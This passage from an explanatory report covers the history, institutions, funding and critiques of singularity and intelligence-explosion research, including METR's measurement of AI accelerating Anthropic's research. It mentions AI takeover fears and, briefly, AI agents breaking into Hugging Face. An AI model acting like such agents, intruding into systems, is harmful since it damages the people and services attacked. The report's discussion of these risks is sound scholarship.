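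Patel's comparison applies best to improvements that a short experiment can confirm, such as faster code, and least to decisions that developers can judge only after months of training a large model. OpenAI's data are evidence against a sudden change, at least up to July, because its models got no better at completing research tasks on their own during seven months in which their benchmark scores rose.

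### What Hinton, Bengio and the company scientists claim

The best-known researchers to put their names to the explosion argument make a conditional claim. Chan and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* came out on 28 September 2026, between Naam's essay and METR's report. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern neural-network research, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

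Their forecast of a tenfold speed-up applies only once AI does all AI research, and Anthropic's own index puts no area of its research at that level. The forecast also assumes high returns and no other bottleneck, so an author can sign it without believing that an explosion has begun or is even likely. Clark has gone further elsewhere. Transformer quotes him as writing that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", but that claim is about automation and leaves open whether the speed-up would compound.

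Naam disagrees with Chan and colleagues less about what AI was doing in 2026 than about what would follow if it did all the research. More measurements like METR's could narrow that disagreement before full automation arrives. If AI's contribution compounds, Anthropic's pace should climb well above double the old one during 2027, without a matching increase in the growth of its computing power. If the pace stays near double while Claude leads a growing share of the work, each further step in automation is adding less progress, as Naam expects.

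## Which organisations and funders built the field?

Good, Moravec and Vinge all wrote about superhuman machines alongside other work, and for decades hardly anyone studied the singularity for a living. That changed between 1991 and 2009, when enthusiasts set up a mailing list, a research institute, an annual conference, a private university and a research centre at Oxford. Technology investors paid for much of this at first, and one large foundation later became the most important donor.

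### From a mailing list to an institute

The first regular meeting place was the Extropians email list, where Hanson held his 1998 debate on Vinge's concept. The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a small membership organisation that Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell founded in the early 1990s. One member, Mark Potts, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in a singularity. Members used the list to argue rather than to do research, but several of them, including Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, later worked on the subject professionally.

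Yudkowsky's "The Singularitarian Principles" (2000) defines a singularitarian as someone who works to bring the singularity about. The same year, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the development of AI. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making AI friendly.

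The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and found a wealthier supporter in Peter Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal. It was still small in 2011, when its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It received larger sums after 2014, when scientists and the public became more interested in the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy recommended two-year grants of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave several million dollars' worth of the platform's currency in 2021.

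The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, spent most of this money on mathematical and philosophical work about how to control advanced AI. It also funded AI Impacts, whose surveys are now the main source on what AI researchers expect. Yudkowsky had founded the institute to hasten the singularity, but by 2024 it had concluded that further AI development would by default lead to human extinction. It was campaigning for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

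### The Singularity Summits and Singularity University

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006, and the Singularity Institute ran it every year until 2012. Kurzweil is the only person on all seven speaker lists, and Yudkowsky is on five.

Some of the speakers disagreed with Kurzweil. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, both critics of his, took part in 2006. The science journalist John Horgan spoke in 2008, the year he dismissed the singularity in print as a religious vision. Gary Marcus spoke in 2009, and the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke in 2012. The organisers were evidently willing to let critics speak, though they chose which ones to invite.

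The summits also led to published work and an early investment in DeepMind. Chalmers wrote that an invitation to the 2009 summit had spurred him to think further about the singularity, and he published his paper on the intelligence explosion the following year. Michael Nielsen, who spoke at the same summit, published an essay in 2011 on what a reasonable person should believe about the singularity. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, as they were starting DeepMind, and used the trip to approach Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Christopher Olah, who later cofounded Anthropic, was on the 2012 programme.

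Singularity University, which is easily confused with the institute, was a separate organisation with a different purpose. According to the Japanese technology site TechWave, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008, with its headquarters at a NASA research park in Silicon Valley. It opened the following year with Google among its early corporate backers. Despite its name, it doesn't award degrees. Its stated mission was to use exponentially improving technologies to solve the world's most serious problems. In 2017 it charged $14,000 for a one-week course for executives and had more applicants than places.

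A course like that assumes the law of accelerating returns is true and teaches managers how to respond to it. Singularity University therefore did a lot to spread Kurzweil's version of the idea but very little to develop the theory.

In December 2012 the institute sold the summit, its own name and its web domain to Singularity University, and it took its present name the following month. After that, the best-known organisation with "singularity" in its name was a training business, and the researchers used other terms instead of "singularity".

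### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its first funding came from James Martin, a British author of computing books who had endowed an Oxford school for research on the problems of the 21st century. Open Philanthropy later became its main donor and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018.

Much of the academic literature on the singularity came from this one institute, including Sandberg's list of nine meanings of the term, Armstrong's study of old predictions, and Müller and Bostrom's survey. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a far wider audience than any of these. Ord also worked at the institute for many years.

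The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, but not for lack of money. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising funds and hiring staff in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

| Organisation | Founders | Main funders | Fate | Kurzweil's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians list, 1991 | Extropy Institute (More and Bell) | Members | The institute closed in 2006 | No part in founding it |
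| Singularity Institute, 2000 | Yudkowsky, with the Atkinses | The Atkinses, Thiel, later Open Philanthropy and Buterin | Became MIRI in 2013 and now campaigns for a halt | A director from 2007 to 2010 |
| Singularity Summit, 2006 | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel | Thiel, with help from Stanford in the first year | Sold to Singularity University in 2012 | Cofounder, and a speaker every year |
| Singularity University, 2009 | Kurzweil and Diamandis | Google and other companies, then course fees | Became a for-profit company, Singularity Group | Cofounder |
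| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | Bostrom | James Martin, later Open Philanthropy | Closed in 2024 | None |

Kurzweil was most involved in the two organisations that addressed the public. The two that paid people to do research were Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, although Kurzweil sat on the board of Yudkowsky's for three years.

### Journals and books

No established journal specialised in the singularity, so the academic debate took place in special issues and edited books. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's paper in 2010 and gave most of two issues to replies in 2012. Uziel Awret edited the symposium, which included philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz, the computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Drew McDermott, the economist Robin Hanson, and Kurzweil himself. The journal was an unusual place for an argument about machine design because its readers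 were interested in minds. Many contributors wrote about consciousness and uploading, which Chalmers had also discussed, instead of his premises about self-improvement. This may help explain why none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment* in 2013. Its editors were the computer scientist Amnon Eden and the philosophers James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. The title is plural because the book treats an explosion of machine intelligence and the enhancement of humans as separate hypotheses. It also has a part for sceptics. Its contributors came from AI, philosophy, neuroscience, economics, physics and biology.

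The editors also had critics reply to most of the chapters and printed the replies directly after them. Hanson answered Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, who argued that an intelligence explosion was likely, and Vinge and Kurzweil both answered Theodore Modis, who argued that the singularity could not happen. The replies are short and seldom settle anything, but they show readers that the chapters' claims are disputed. The contributors were less new to the field than their range of disciplines suggests. The biologist Dennis Bray, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the neuroscientist Randal Koene, for example, had all spoken at the summits.

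Springer published a second collection, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, in 2017. Armstrong co-edited it, and it included MIRI's technical research agenda. By then the emphasis had moved from whether a singularity would happen to how people could survive one.

The big historians had their own collection, *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures* (2020), edited by Andrey Korotayev and David LePoire. It covers the long acceleration of life and society and includes chapters by Panov and Modis. The big historians are a largely separate community, with roots in Russian social science and physics and few ties to Silicon Valley funders. They treat the singularity as a turning point in a historical curve, so they had little reason to cite AI safety research, and AI safety researchers seldom cite them.

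Researchers who want to build human-level AI have met every year since 2008 at a conference on artificial general intelligence, which grew out of a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Goertzel and Hutter steer it, and Springer publishes its proceedings. The conference has continued since the Singularity Summit ended.

### Is there a discipline called singularity studies?

Some writers describe "singularity studies" as an interdisciplinary academic field that covers the ethics of AI, its effects on society, communication between people and machines, and the redesign of social institutions. The main organisation that uses the label is the Japan Society of Singularity Studies. Kento Sasano, an information scientist and entrepreneur, founded it in 2024 and is its president.

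The society has used a Japanese blogging platform to publish introductory lessons and the preface to a textbook. Sasano describes singularity studies as a way of looking at today's problems and institutions from the standpoint of a future technological turning point. In 2025 he argued that the singularity had already arrived, because AI had come to shape the information that society relies on. His research is mostly about education, including a method in which pupils learn by teaching an AI system. This work has little to do with returns exponents or takeoff speeds, and it hardly continues the subject that Good and Vinge wrote about.

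There is very little evidence for the claim, also found in accounts of the discipline, that Oxford, Stanford and Keio University in Tokyo have set up dedicated programmes since the 2010s. The closest match at Oxford is the Future of Humanity Institute, but it opened in 2005, didn't call its work singularity studies and no longer exists. Stanford cooperated on the first Singularity Summit, which was a conference. The clearest link at Keio is Sasano himself, a senior researcher at one of its research institutes. None of these is a degree or a department of singularity studies.

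Japanese interest in the singularity is older and broader than the society. In 2014, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan ran a feature, *人類とICTの未来*, whose English title is a question about whether only 30 years remain until the singularity, which would be almost exactly Kurzweil's date. According to Dentsu-ho, a publication of the advertising company Dentsu, the Japanese edition of *Wired* held a summit in Tokyo in 2015 for more than 600 people, with support from the economy ministry. The audience heard an appeal to "trigger the Singularity from Japan" with a planned supercomputer about a hundred times faster than the country's best-known machine.

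*Viewing Singularity from Various Perspectives* (2018), a paper for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, criticised discussions of the singularity as ambiguous or merely defending one side's position. It proposed a model that would connect technology, industry and government.

Other Japanese researchers use another name, "post-singularity symbiosis". They study how humanity could survive and develop alongside superintelligence, both by analysing and guiding it and by enhancing people. Yoshinori Okamoto presents this as a way to reduce the risk of human extinction, distinct from conventional AI alignment. He announced a first workshop at a major American AI conference in March 2025. "Singularity studies" is therefore only one of several labels used in Japan, and it has hardly spread to other countries.

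### The same questions under other names

The word "singularity" is still common in public discussion. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), for example, responds to Altman's announcement. But most people who now study the possibility avoid the word, for reasons Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence*. It had acquired too many meanings and techno-utopian associations, so he preferred more precise terms.

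There was also a practical reason. Once researchers had separated the questions, most of them turned out to belong to subjects with methods of their own. Whether ideas get harder to find is a question for growth economists, who had Jones's equation long before anyone applied it to AI. When machines will match people is a question for forecasters, and whether anyone can control those machines is a question for AI safety. A young economist can publish a paper on research productivity far more easily than one on the singularity. (Nordhaus did put the word in a title, but he was 79 and had a Nobel Prize.)

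Forethought is the closest successor to the Oxford institute. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson study intelligence explosions and their consequences there, funded by philanthropists close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Davidson wrote his earlier reports on explosive growth and takeoff speeds at Open Philanthropy, which also published Roodman's study. The foundation therefore employed its own researchers as well as funding other people's research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

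Epoch AI, which Jaime Sevilla and others founded in 2022, collects data needed to model self-improvement, such as how fast software gets more efficient. Open Philanthropy was its main early funder. Epoch has also worked for AI companies. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems. Epoch disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced a record score on the test. This is a reason for other groups to check Epoch's estimates of research productivity, though it doesn't make them wrong.

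METR began in 2022 as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent the following year under Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher. Donations fund it, including about $17 million committed in 2024 by the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organiser TED. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them, Anthropic included, for access to unreleased models.

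AI companies now pay for some of the most relevant research, because they need to know how much of their own work AI can do. Anthropic's index of automated research addresses almost the same question as Good's 1965 paper, but a library catalogue search for "singularity" would not find it.

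## Does the field depend on a few prominent advocates?

A field can depend on a few people for ideas, public attention, money or evidence, and the consequences differ. If a famous advocate retires, the field may get less press, but its arguments are as good as before. If the only company with the relevant data stops sharing it, research can stall without the public noticing.

Research on the singularity hardly depends on Kurzweil in any of these ways today, although for years he publicised it more than anyone else. It does depend on small groups, especially for money and evidence.

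| What the field needs | Dependence on Kurzweil | Dependence on any small group |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Slight | Strong at first, weaker since economists joined |
| Public attention | Strong until about 2022 | Moderate, now mainly on company leaders |
| Money | Almost none for research | Strong, on a few donors and AI companies |
| Evidence | Almost none | Very strong on the question of whether AI speeds up AI research |

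### Ideas

Without Kurzweil, the field would lack the law of accelerating returns, the date 2045 and a few growth equations. Ord still cites him for those equations, alongside Solomonoff and Moravec. The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on him, because it comes from Good. Thorstad, who rejects that argument, credits Vinge and Kurzweil with bringing the singularity to the public, but the defenders he names are Chalmers, Bostrom, Good, Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, coauthor of a standard AI textbook.

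Nobody appears to have published a citation study of the singularity literature. The table below gives this report's own count of works by six well-known writers in the reference lists of three papers. Chalmers lists 50 works in all, Thorstad 72 and Ord 35.

| Writer | Chalmers, 2010 | Thorstad, 2024 | Ord, 2026 | What the papers mainly cite the writer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1 | 1 | 2 | Publicity, forecasts and growth equations |
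| Vinge | 2 | 1 | 1 | The word "singularity", and publicity |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1 | The intelligence explosion |
| Yudkowsky | 4 | 3 | 1 | Self-improvement, the three schools and the control of AI |
| Bostrom | 4 | 5 | 1 | Superintelligence, its risks and brain emulation |
| Hanson | 3 | 0 | 0 | Uploaded minds and economics |

The six wrote or cowrote 31 of the 157 works, about a fifth, and Kurzweil had a part in only four. They account for 30% of the 2010 list but about 15% of each later list. Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec share one of the works, so it appears in two rows.

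Three papers are a very small sample. All three are about the intelligence explosion, so a count of references in papers from Kurzweil's own school or by the big historians would probably give him a larger share. The count also gives equal weight to works a paper relies on and works it disputes. For example, Thorstad cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* largely to dispute it. Good has only one entry in each list, but all three papers quote the same passage from him and build on it.

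A small group supplied most of the early ideas. In a 2012 paper on machine ethics, Muehlhauser and Helm credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and cited nine works for the danger that the resulting machine might not share human goals. Five of the nine were by Bostrom or people connected with the Singularity Institute. Recent writers still start from the same few sources. El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that both the *AI 2027* scenario and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rest on the reasoning that Good and Bostrom set out. Luuk, who argues against a fast takeoff, takes his opponents' position from Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom he calls the canonical sources.

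The newer mathematical work depends on a different person, Tom Davidson, who wrote or cowrote seven of the 35 works in Ord's list, more than the six older writers put together. Ord thanks him for discussions, and Thorstad thanks him for comments on a paper that argues for the opposite conclusion. Evidently, few people work on these models.

Readers can check a published model without its author, so the field's reliance on a few prominent advocates matters less. Whitfill and Wu, for example, changed the same kind of growth model and got a result that could rule out an explosion driven by software alone. Other parts of the argument have separate origins, such as Jones's equation, which comes from economics. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, five years before Good's paper, that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting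 AI Safety*.

### Public attention

Kurzweil mattered most to the idea's public profile. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that people had discussed the singularity mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops. He thought its speculative flavour had perhaps put academics off. A bestselling author who gave a definite date could easily become the idea's public face then.

That changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Truthdig's critical article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yudkowsky and OpenAI, but not Kurzweil, as sources of the public fear of AI. By 2026 Altman, Musk and Clark were announcing that the singularity had begun, and the press covered them as it had once covered Kurzweil.

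Company leaders have replaced futurists as the chief public advocates. Unlike Kurzweil, who could only predict what others would build, they can also build the technology, delay it or decide which results to publish. They have better information than any futurist had, and a much larger financial interest in what people believe.

AI companies have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress. A six-month lead over rivals is a modest advantage if progress is slow, but it could be decisive if AI will soon build its own successors, and investors should then pay far more for a share of the company. Warnings of danger can also help a large company if they lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But they can lead to rules that restrict the company itself, and they frighten customers and staff, so commercial interest doesn't always favour exaggeration. METR thought Anthropic's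 public report in August understated the acceleration, and by the autumn the company was telling prospective investors that it might soon cross its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its research had moved on in between, so this doesn't prove that it told the two audiences different things, but it does show why executives' statements can't replace measurements.

The views of people with less to gain are useful evidence here. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he signed Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion. AI Impacts' surveys of researchers are stronger evidence, because respondents can't use anonymous answers to raise money. The median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion roughly even odds of being broadly correct, though researchers may still be too enthusiastic about their own field.

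### How much do 1,100 signatures show?

More than 1,100 people signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, so concern about the speed of AI development extends well beyond a handful of futurists.

The number of signatories is weaker evidence of support for the singularity hypothesis, because people can want to slow AI down out of fear of unemployment, cyberattacks or the power of large companies, without expecting machines to set off an intelligence explosion. Signing a letter also differs from defending an argument. Chan and colleagues' paper had only 22 authors, but each put their name to a specific mechanism and the conditions under which it would work.

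A list of signatures also can't show what share of researchers agree, because people who disagree don't sign. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to almost 20,000 researchers' addresses. Even if all 1,100 signatories had been on that list, they would have made up less than 6% of it. The rest might have objected, agreed but declined to sign, or never seen the letter. A survey is better evidence because opponents can respond too, although only about a tenth of the people invited to that one replied.

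The letter is good evidence that the concern is widespread, but poor evidence that its signatories reached their views independently. If many of them had read the same book by Bostrom, their agreement would reflect how widely it was read as well as how good its arguments were.

### Money

Kurzweil was never a main funder of the research, so researchers could lose his support without losing their salaries.

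The field does seem to depend on a few large donors. Besides the Singularity Institute and Singularity University, Thorstad lists eleven organisations where the singularity hypothesis has influenced discussion of the risks from AI: ten research centres and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has funded at least five of the centres, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

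According to Thorstad, the singularity hypothesis helped persuade donors in the effective altruism movement to move money from global health and development towards preventing catastrophes such as an AI takeover. Some of that money paid for more research on AI takeover. If the hypothesis is right, the donors responded sensibly to a neglected danger, but the research they funded can't count as independent confirmation that they were right to fund it.

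Donors can influence a field without dictating its conclusions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a single "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). They say this approach depends on values that most people don't share and suits the interests of elites who help create the risks. When they released an earlier version in 2021, they wrote that colleagues had worried that funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. This is their own testimony, and it doesn't prove that a funder would have retaliated. But the worry alone could discourage criticism by leading young researchers to choose safer topics.

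However, the same network has also supported criticism. Thorstad presented his case against the singularity hypothesis at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre funded by effective altruist donors. In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. The donors evidently tolerate disagreement, at least on questions they already consider important.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed how fragile this arrangement was. Its founder's Future Fund, one of the field's largest funders, had committed about $160 million to long-term causes, including AI safety, in its first seven months. The fund's staff resigned when the exchange failed, and many grant recipients lost money they had expected. Research on AI continued, partly because Open Philanthropy and other donors stepped in, but the field became even more dependent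 on its largest funder.

AI companies have since become another source of money. That makes researchers less dependent on philanthropists but more dependent on firms that profit from the technology.

### Evidence

Researchers in the field need almost no evidence from Kurzweil. He based his charts of computing power on public records of machines and their prices, so anyone can check the charts.

Almost everyone depends on a few sources for evidence on AI's part in AI research. The main ones are AI Impacts' surveys, Epoch AI's data on software and METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic. METR's report is the most direct measurement of how much AI speeds up that research, but it covers only one company.

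The AI Futures Project, Cotra and Christiano all drew alarming conclusions from that one measurement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If Anthropic's benchmark index exaggerates its recent progress, all of them are too alarmed.

Other sciences also depend on rare equipment. When physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, only the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could produce the particle in sufficient numbers. But two separate teams found it using different detectors, and both published their analyses, so other physicists didn't have to trust one laboratory's summary. AI research lacks this kind of independent check, since no outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

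The companies decide who has access to their unreleased models and what the public may see, even though the results affect the companies' value and how strictly governments regulate them. This is a greater problem than the small number of people who will ever have access, which alone need not make the evidence unreliable. METR refuses payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because it still needs the companies to invite it back.

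### What happened when prominent figures left

If a field depends on particular people or institutions, it should weaken when they are gone. Two losses in 2024 provide a rough test. Vinge died on 20 March, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed less than four weeks later.

Research on intelligence explosions grew after the Future of Humanity Institute closed. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated the returns to software research, and Whitfill and Wu studied computing bottlenecks. Some of the institute's work also continued elsewhere. Ord, one of its former researchers, was working at another Oxford centre, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, by the time he published his theorem on generation time in 2026.

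Neither departure is a strong test of whether the field depends on a few advocates. Vinge was 79 and had added little to the theory in years, so his death couldn't interrupt much research. The institute had been unable to hire since 2020, which gave its staff time to find other jobs. Good and Solomonoff both died in 2009, and Chalmers's paper brought their arguments to philosophers a year later. Their ideas could still spread after their deaths, but they needed someone else to take them up.

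A study of the life sciences suggests a better test. In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose stars survived. After a death, the star's collaborators published far less in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

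A field can thus depend heavily on a star and still grow after the star has gone, so total output doesn't show whether one person dominated it. Testing that would require comparing what insiders and outsiders published before and after the departure, and doing the same for similar fields that lost nobody. Singularity research has no such comparison group, and AI changed so much after 2024 that the field would have attracted newcomers anyway. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are also still alive, so the more revealing departures haven't happened.

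### Is it a religion?

Critics have often called the singularity a religious idea. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, examined that claim in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) by comparing popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and other AI enthusiasts with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found the same pattern in both: dissatisfaction with the present world, the expectation of a new one, and the promise of a perfected body to live in it. In the modern version, a computer that holds a copy of the mind replaces the resurrected body. Geraci also visited roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and studied users of the virtual world Second Life. He thinks such books attract readers and also bring prestige and research money to robotics.

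Geraci's comparison fits Kurzweil, who promises a longer life in a better body, but it is a poor match for Jones's growth equation and METR's benchmark analysis. He chose authors with dramatic visions, which makes sense in a study of those visions, but his findings can't be extended to everyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is possible.

An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares stories about technology with the stages of a religious prophecy. Trials leave only the worthy, humanity's survival is at stake, and then a rescue comes, from a god in religious versions and from a scientific or political breakthrough in secular ones. The pattern is general enough to fit a story about an asteroid, one of the essay's own examples. Asteroids can hit the Earth, so fitting the pattern isn't evidence that a danger is unreal.

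The anthropologist Abou Farman reached a different conclusion from Geraci. For *On Not Dying* (2020), he did fieldwork in the United States among people who hope to escape death through freezing, medicine or the transfer of their minds to computers. Farman argues that their hopes grow out of secular thought and its tensions, and are not religion in disguise. In his view, science led people to stop expecting an afterlife, but also to see the body and mind as things they might repair. He studied people who want to live forever, though, and few of the economists and forecasters who model AI progress are among them.

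Some believers kept expecting superhuman AI after they came to fear it, which is another difficulty for the religious reading. Thorstad recalls that in 2001 Yudkowsky declared "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" to be the interim meaning of life. Yudkowsky later decided that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, as Good had also come to suspect, yet both men still expected it. If their belief had rested only on hope of salvation, they should have dropped it when they lost that hope. This doesn't refute Geraci, because religions also predict disasters, but it does count against wishful thinking as a full explanation.

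### Is it a closed community?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, focus on shared ideology rather than religion. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they argue that transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism belong together, and that the drive to build AGI continues a tradition that began with twentieth-century eugenics. Their evidence comes from tracing texts, personal connections and funders. The connections are real. Hanson, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were all on the Extropians list in the 1990s, and the same donors later supported several of the groups.

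However, the label can hide important disagreements. It covers both people racing to build superintelligence and people who want governments to forbid it. It also leaves out much of the research on acceleration, such as Nordhaus's economic tests and the work of the big historians. A shared intellectual history may explain why some people became interested in the question, but it can't show whether their estimates of research productivity are right.

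In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how ideas spread through the AI safety community. They use "epistemic culture" to mean the habits through which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They trace the origins of three core ideas, effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and examine four ways the community passes them on: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might find the subject through a careers website, learn its vocabulary on a forum, win a prize for an essay and then write papers that cite other members.

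This process can lead a large group to take a small group's assumptions for granted. Ten new researchers who enter the field this way don't bring ten independent opinions. But every discipline trains its newcomers, and chemistry departments also teach students which questions matter. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth without comparing it with others, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than, say, economics.

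Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities. They escaped academia's baggage but may have lost some of its strengths, likely including criticism from people with no connection to the group. Hanson, the field's best-known internal critic, seriously disagreed with Yudkowsky in their 2008 debate, but he was very much part of the field. Yudkowsky's institute published the book version, whose title page describes Hanson as a research associate of Bostrom's institute. More recent criticism has come from people less connected to the group, such as Luuk at Pfizer and the economists who study whether ideas get harder to find.

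### Is the story more persuasive than the evidence?

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, suggest that the threat itself attracts people. The sociologist Max Weber described charisma as a quality that sets a person apart and makes others treat them as having superhuman powers. Agar and Vilaça apply this idea to dangers. Just as people care more about saving Siberian tigers than endangered blind mole-rats, they find Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, more gripping than climate change.

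They also borrow two ideas from other fields. The economist Robert Shiller has argued that simple stories spread like viruses and influence what people buy and sell. The psychologist Elke Weber holds that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. If both are right, a film about killer robots could draw concern away from climate change without telling anyone anything new about either danger.

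Agar and Vilaça separate good reasons for worry from bad ones by asking whether a change in concern comes from new evidence. They call a report that warming is faster than scientists had thought an intrinsic cause of concern, and a film with good actors an extrinsic one. They accept that superintelligence is possible and that ChatGPT gave people some real reason to worry more, but suspect that films account for part of the increase in worry. They offer no data on how large that part is and don't try to estimate how likely superintelligence is.

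Their distinction is useful, but it can also be used against their conclusion. Since they wrote in early 2025, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, and METR has estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Both are intrinsic causes by their definition. If people worry more about AI in late 2026 than they did in 2024, at least some of the increase is due to what AI systems have done.

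If the story itself attracts the public, rather than the people telling it, the field's public appeal depends even less on particular people than it seems to. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Altman tell very different versions, and all have found audiences. If one of them left, someone else would probably fill the role.

### Does it matter where the idea came from?

The usual reply to these studies is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe had expanded from a very dense beginning, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it resembled the biblical creation. In the 1960s radio astronomers detected the faint radiation that such a beginning should have left, and Lemaître's religion then had no bearing on whether to accept the theory.

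This reply works well for arguments that readers can check. Ord's theorem, if valid, would still be valid even if a company had paid for it. The same is true of Thorstad's objections, whatever his motives. Critics who show only that singularity believers resemble a church or share donors have not found a mistake in the explosion argument.

The reply is much weaker when readers have to rely on someone's word. Most people can't judge whether returns to AI research are high enough for an intelligence explosion, so they ask how many experts think so. That number is weaker evidence if the experts got their view from one another. Suppose each independent judgement in favour doubles the odds that a claim is true. Ten such judgements multiply the odds by 1,024, but if nine of the experts are repeating the tenth, the odds only double.

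Funding can also influence which evidence exists. A donor who finds an intelligence explosion plausible may pay for 20 studies of how it could happen and two of what might prevent it. Even if all 22 were honest and competent, a reader who counted them would get a misleading impression. The remedy is to pay for the missing studies, since dismissing the existing ones would discard good work.

Lemaître's critics could wait for a measurement that any radio astronomer could repeat. To test the estimate of AI's effect on its own development, other groups would have to repeat METR's investigation at other companies and publish enough evidence for sceptics to check. Until then, anyone who uses the current estimate has to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's decisions about what to release.
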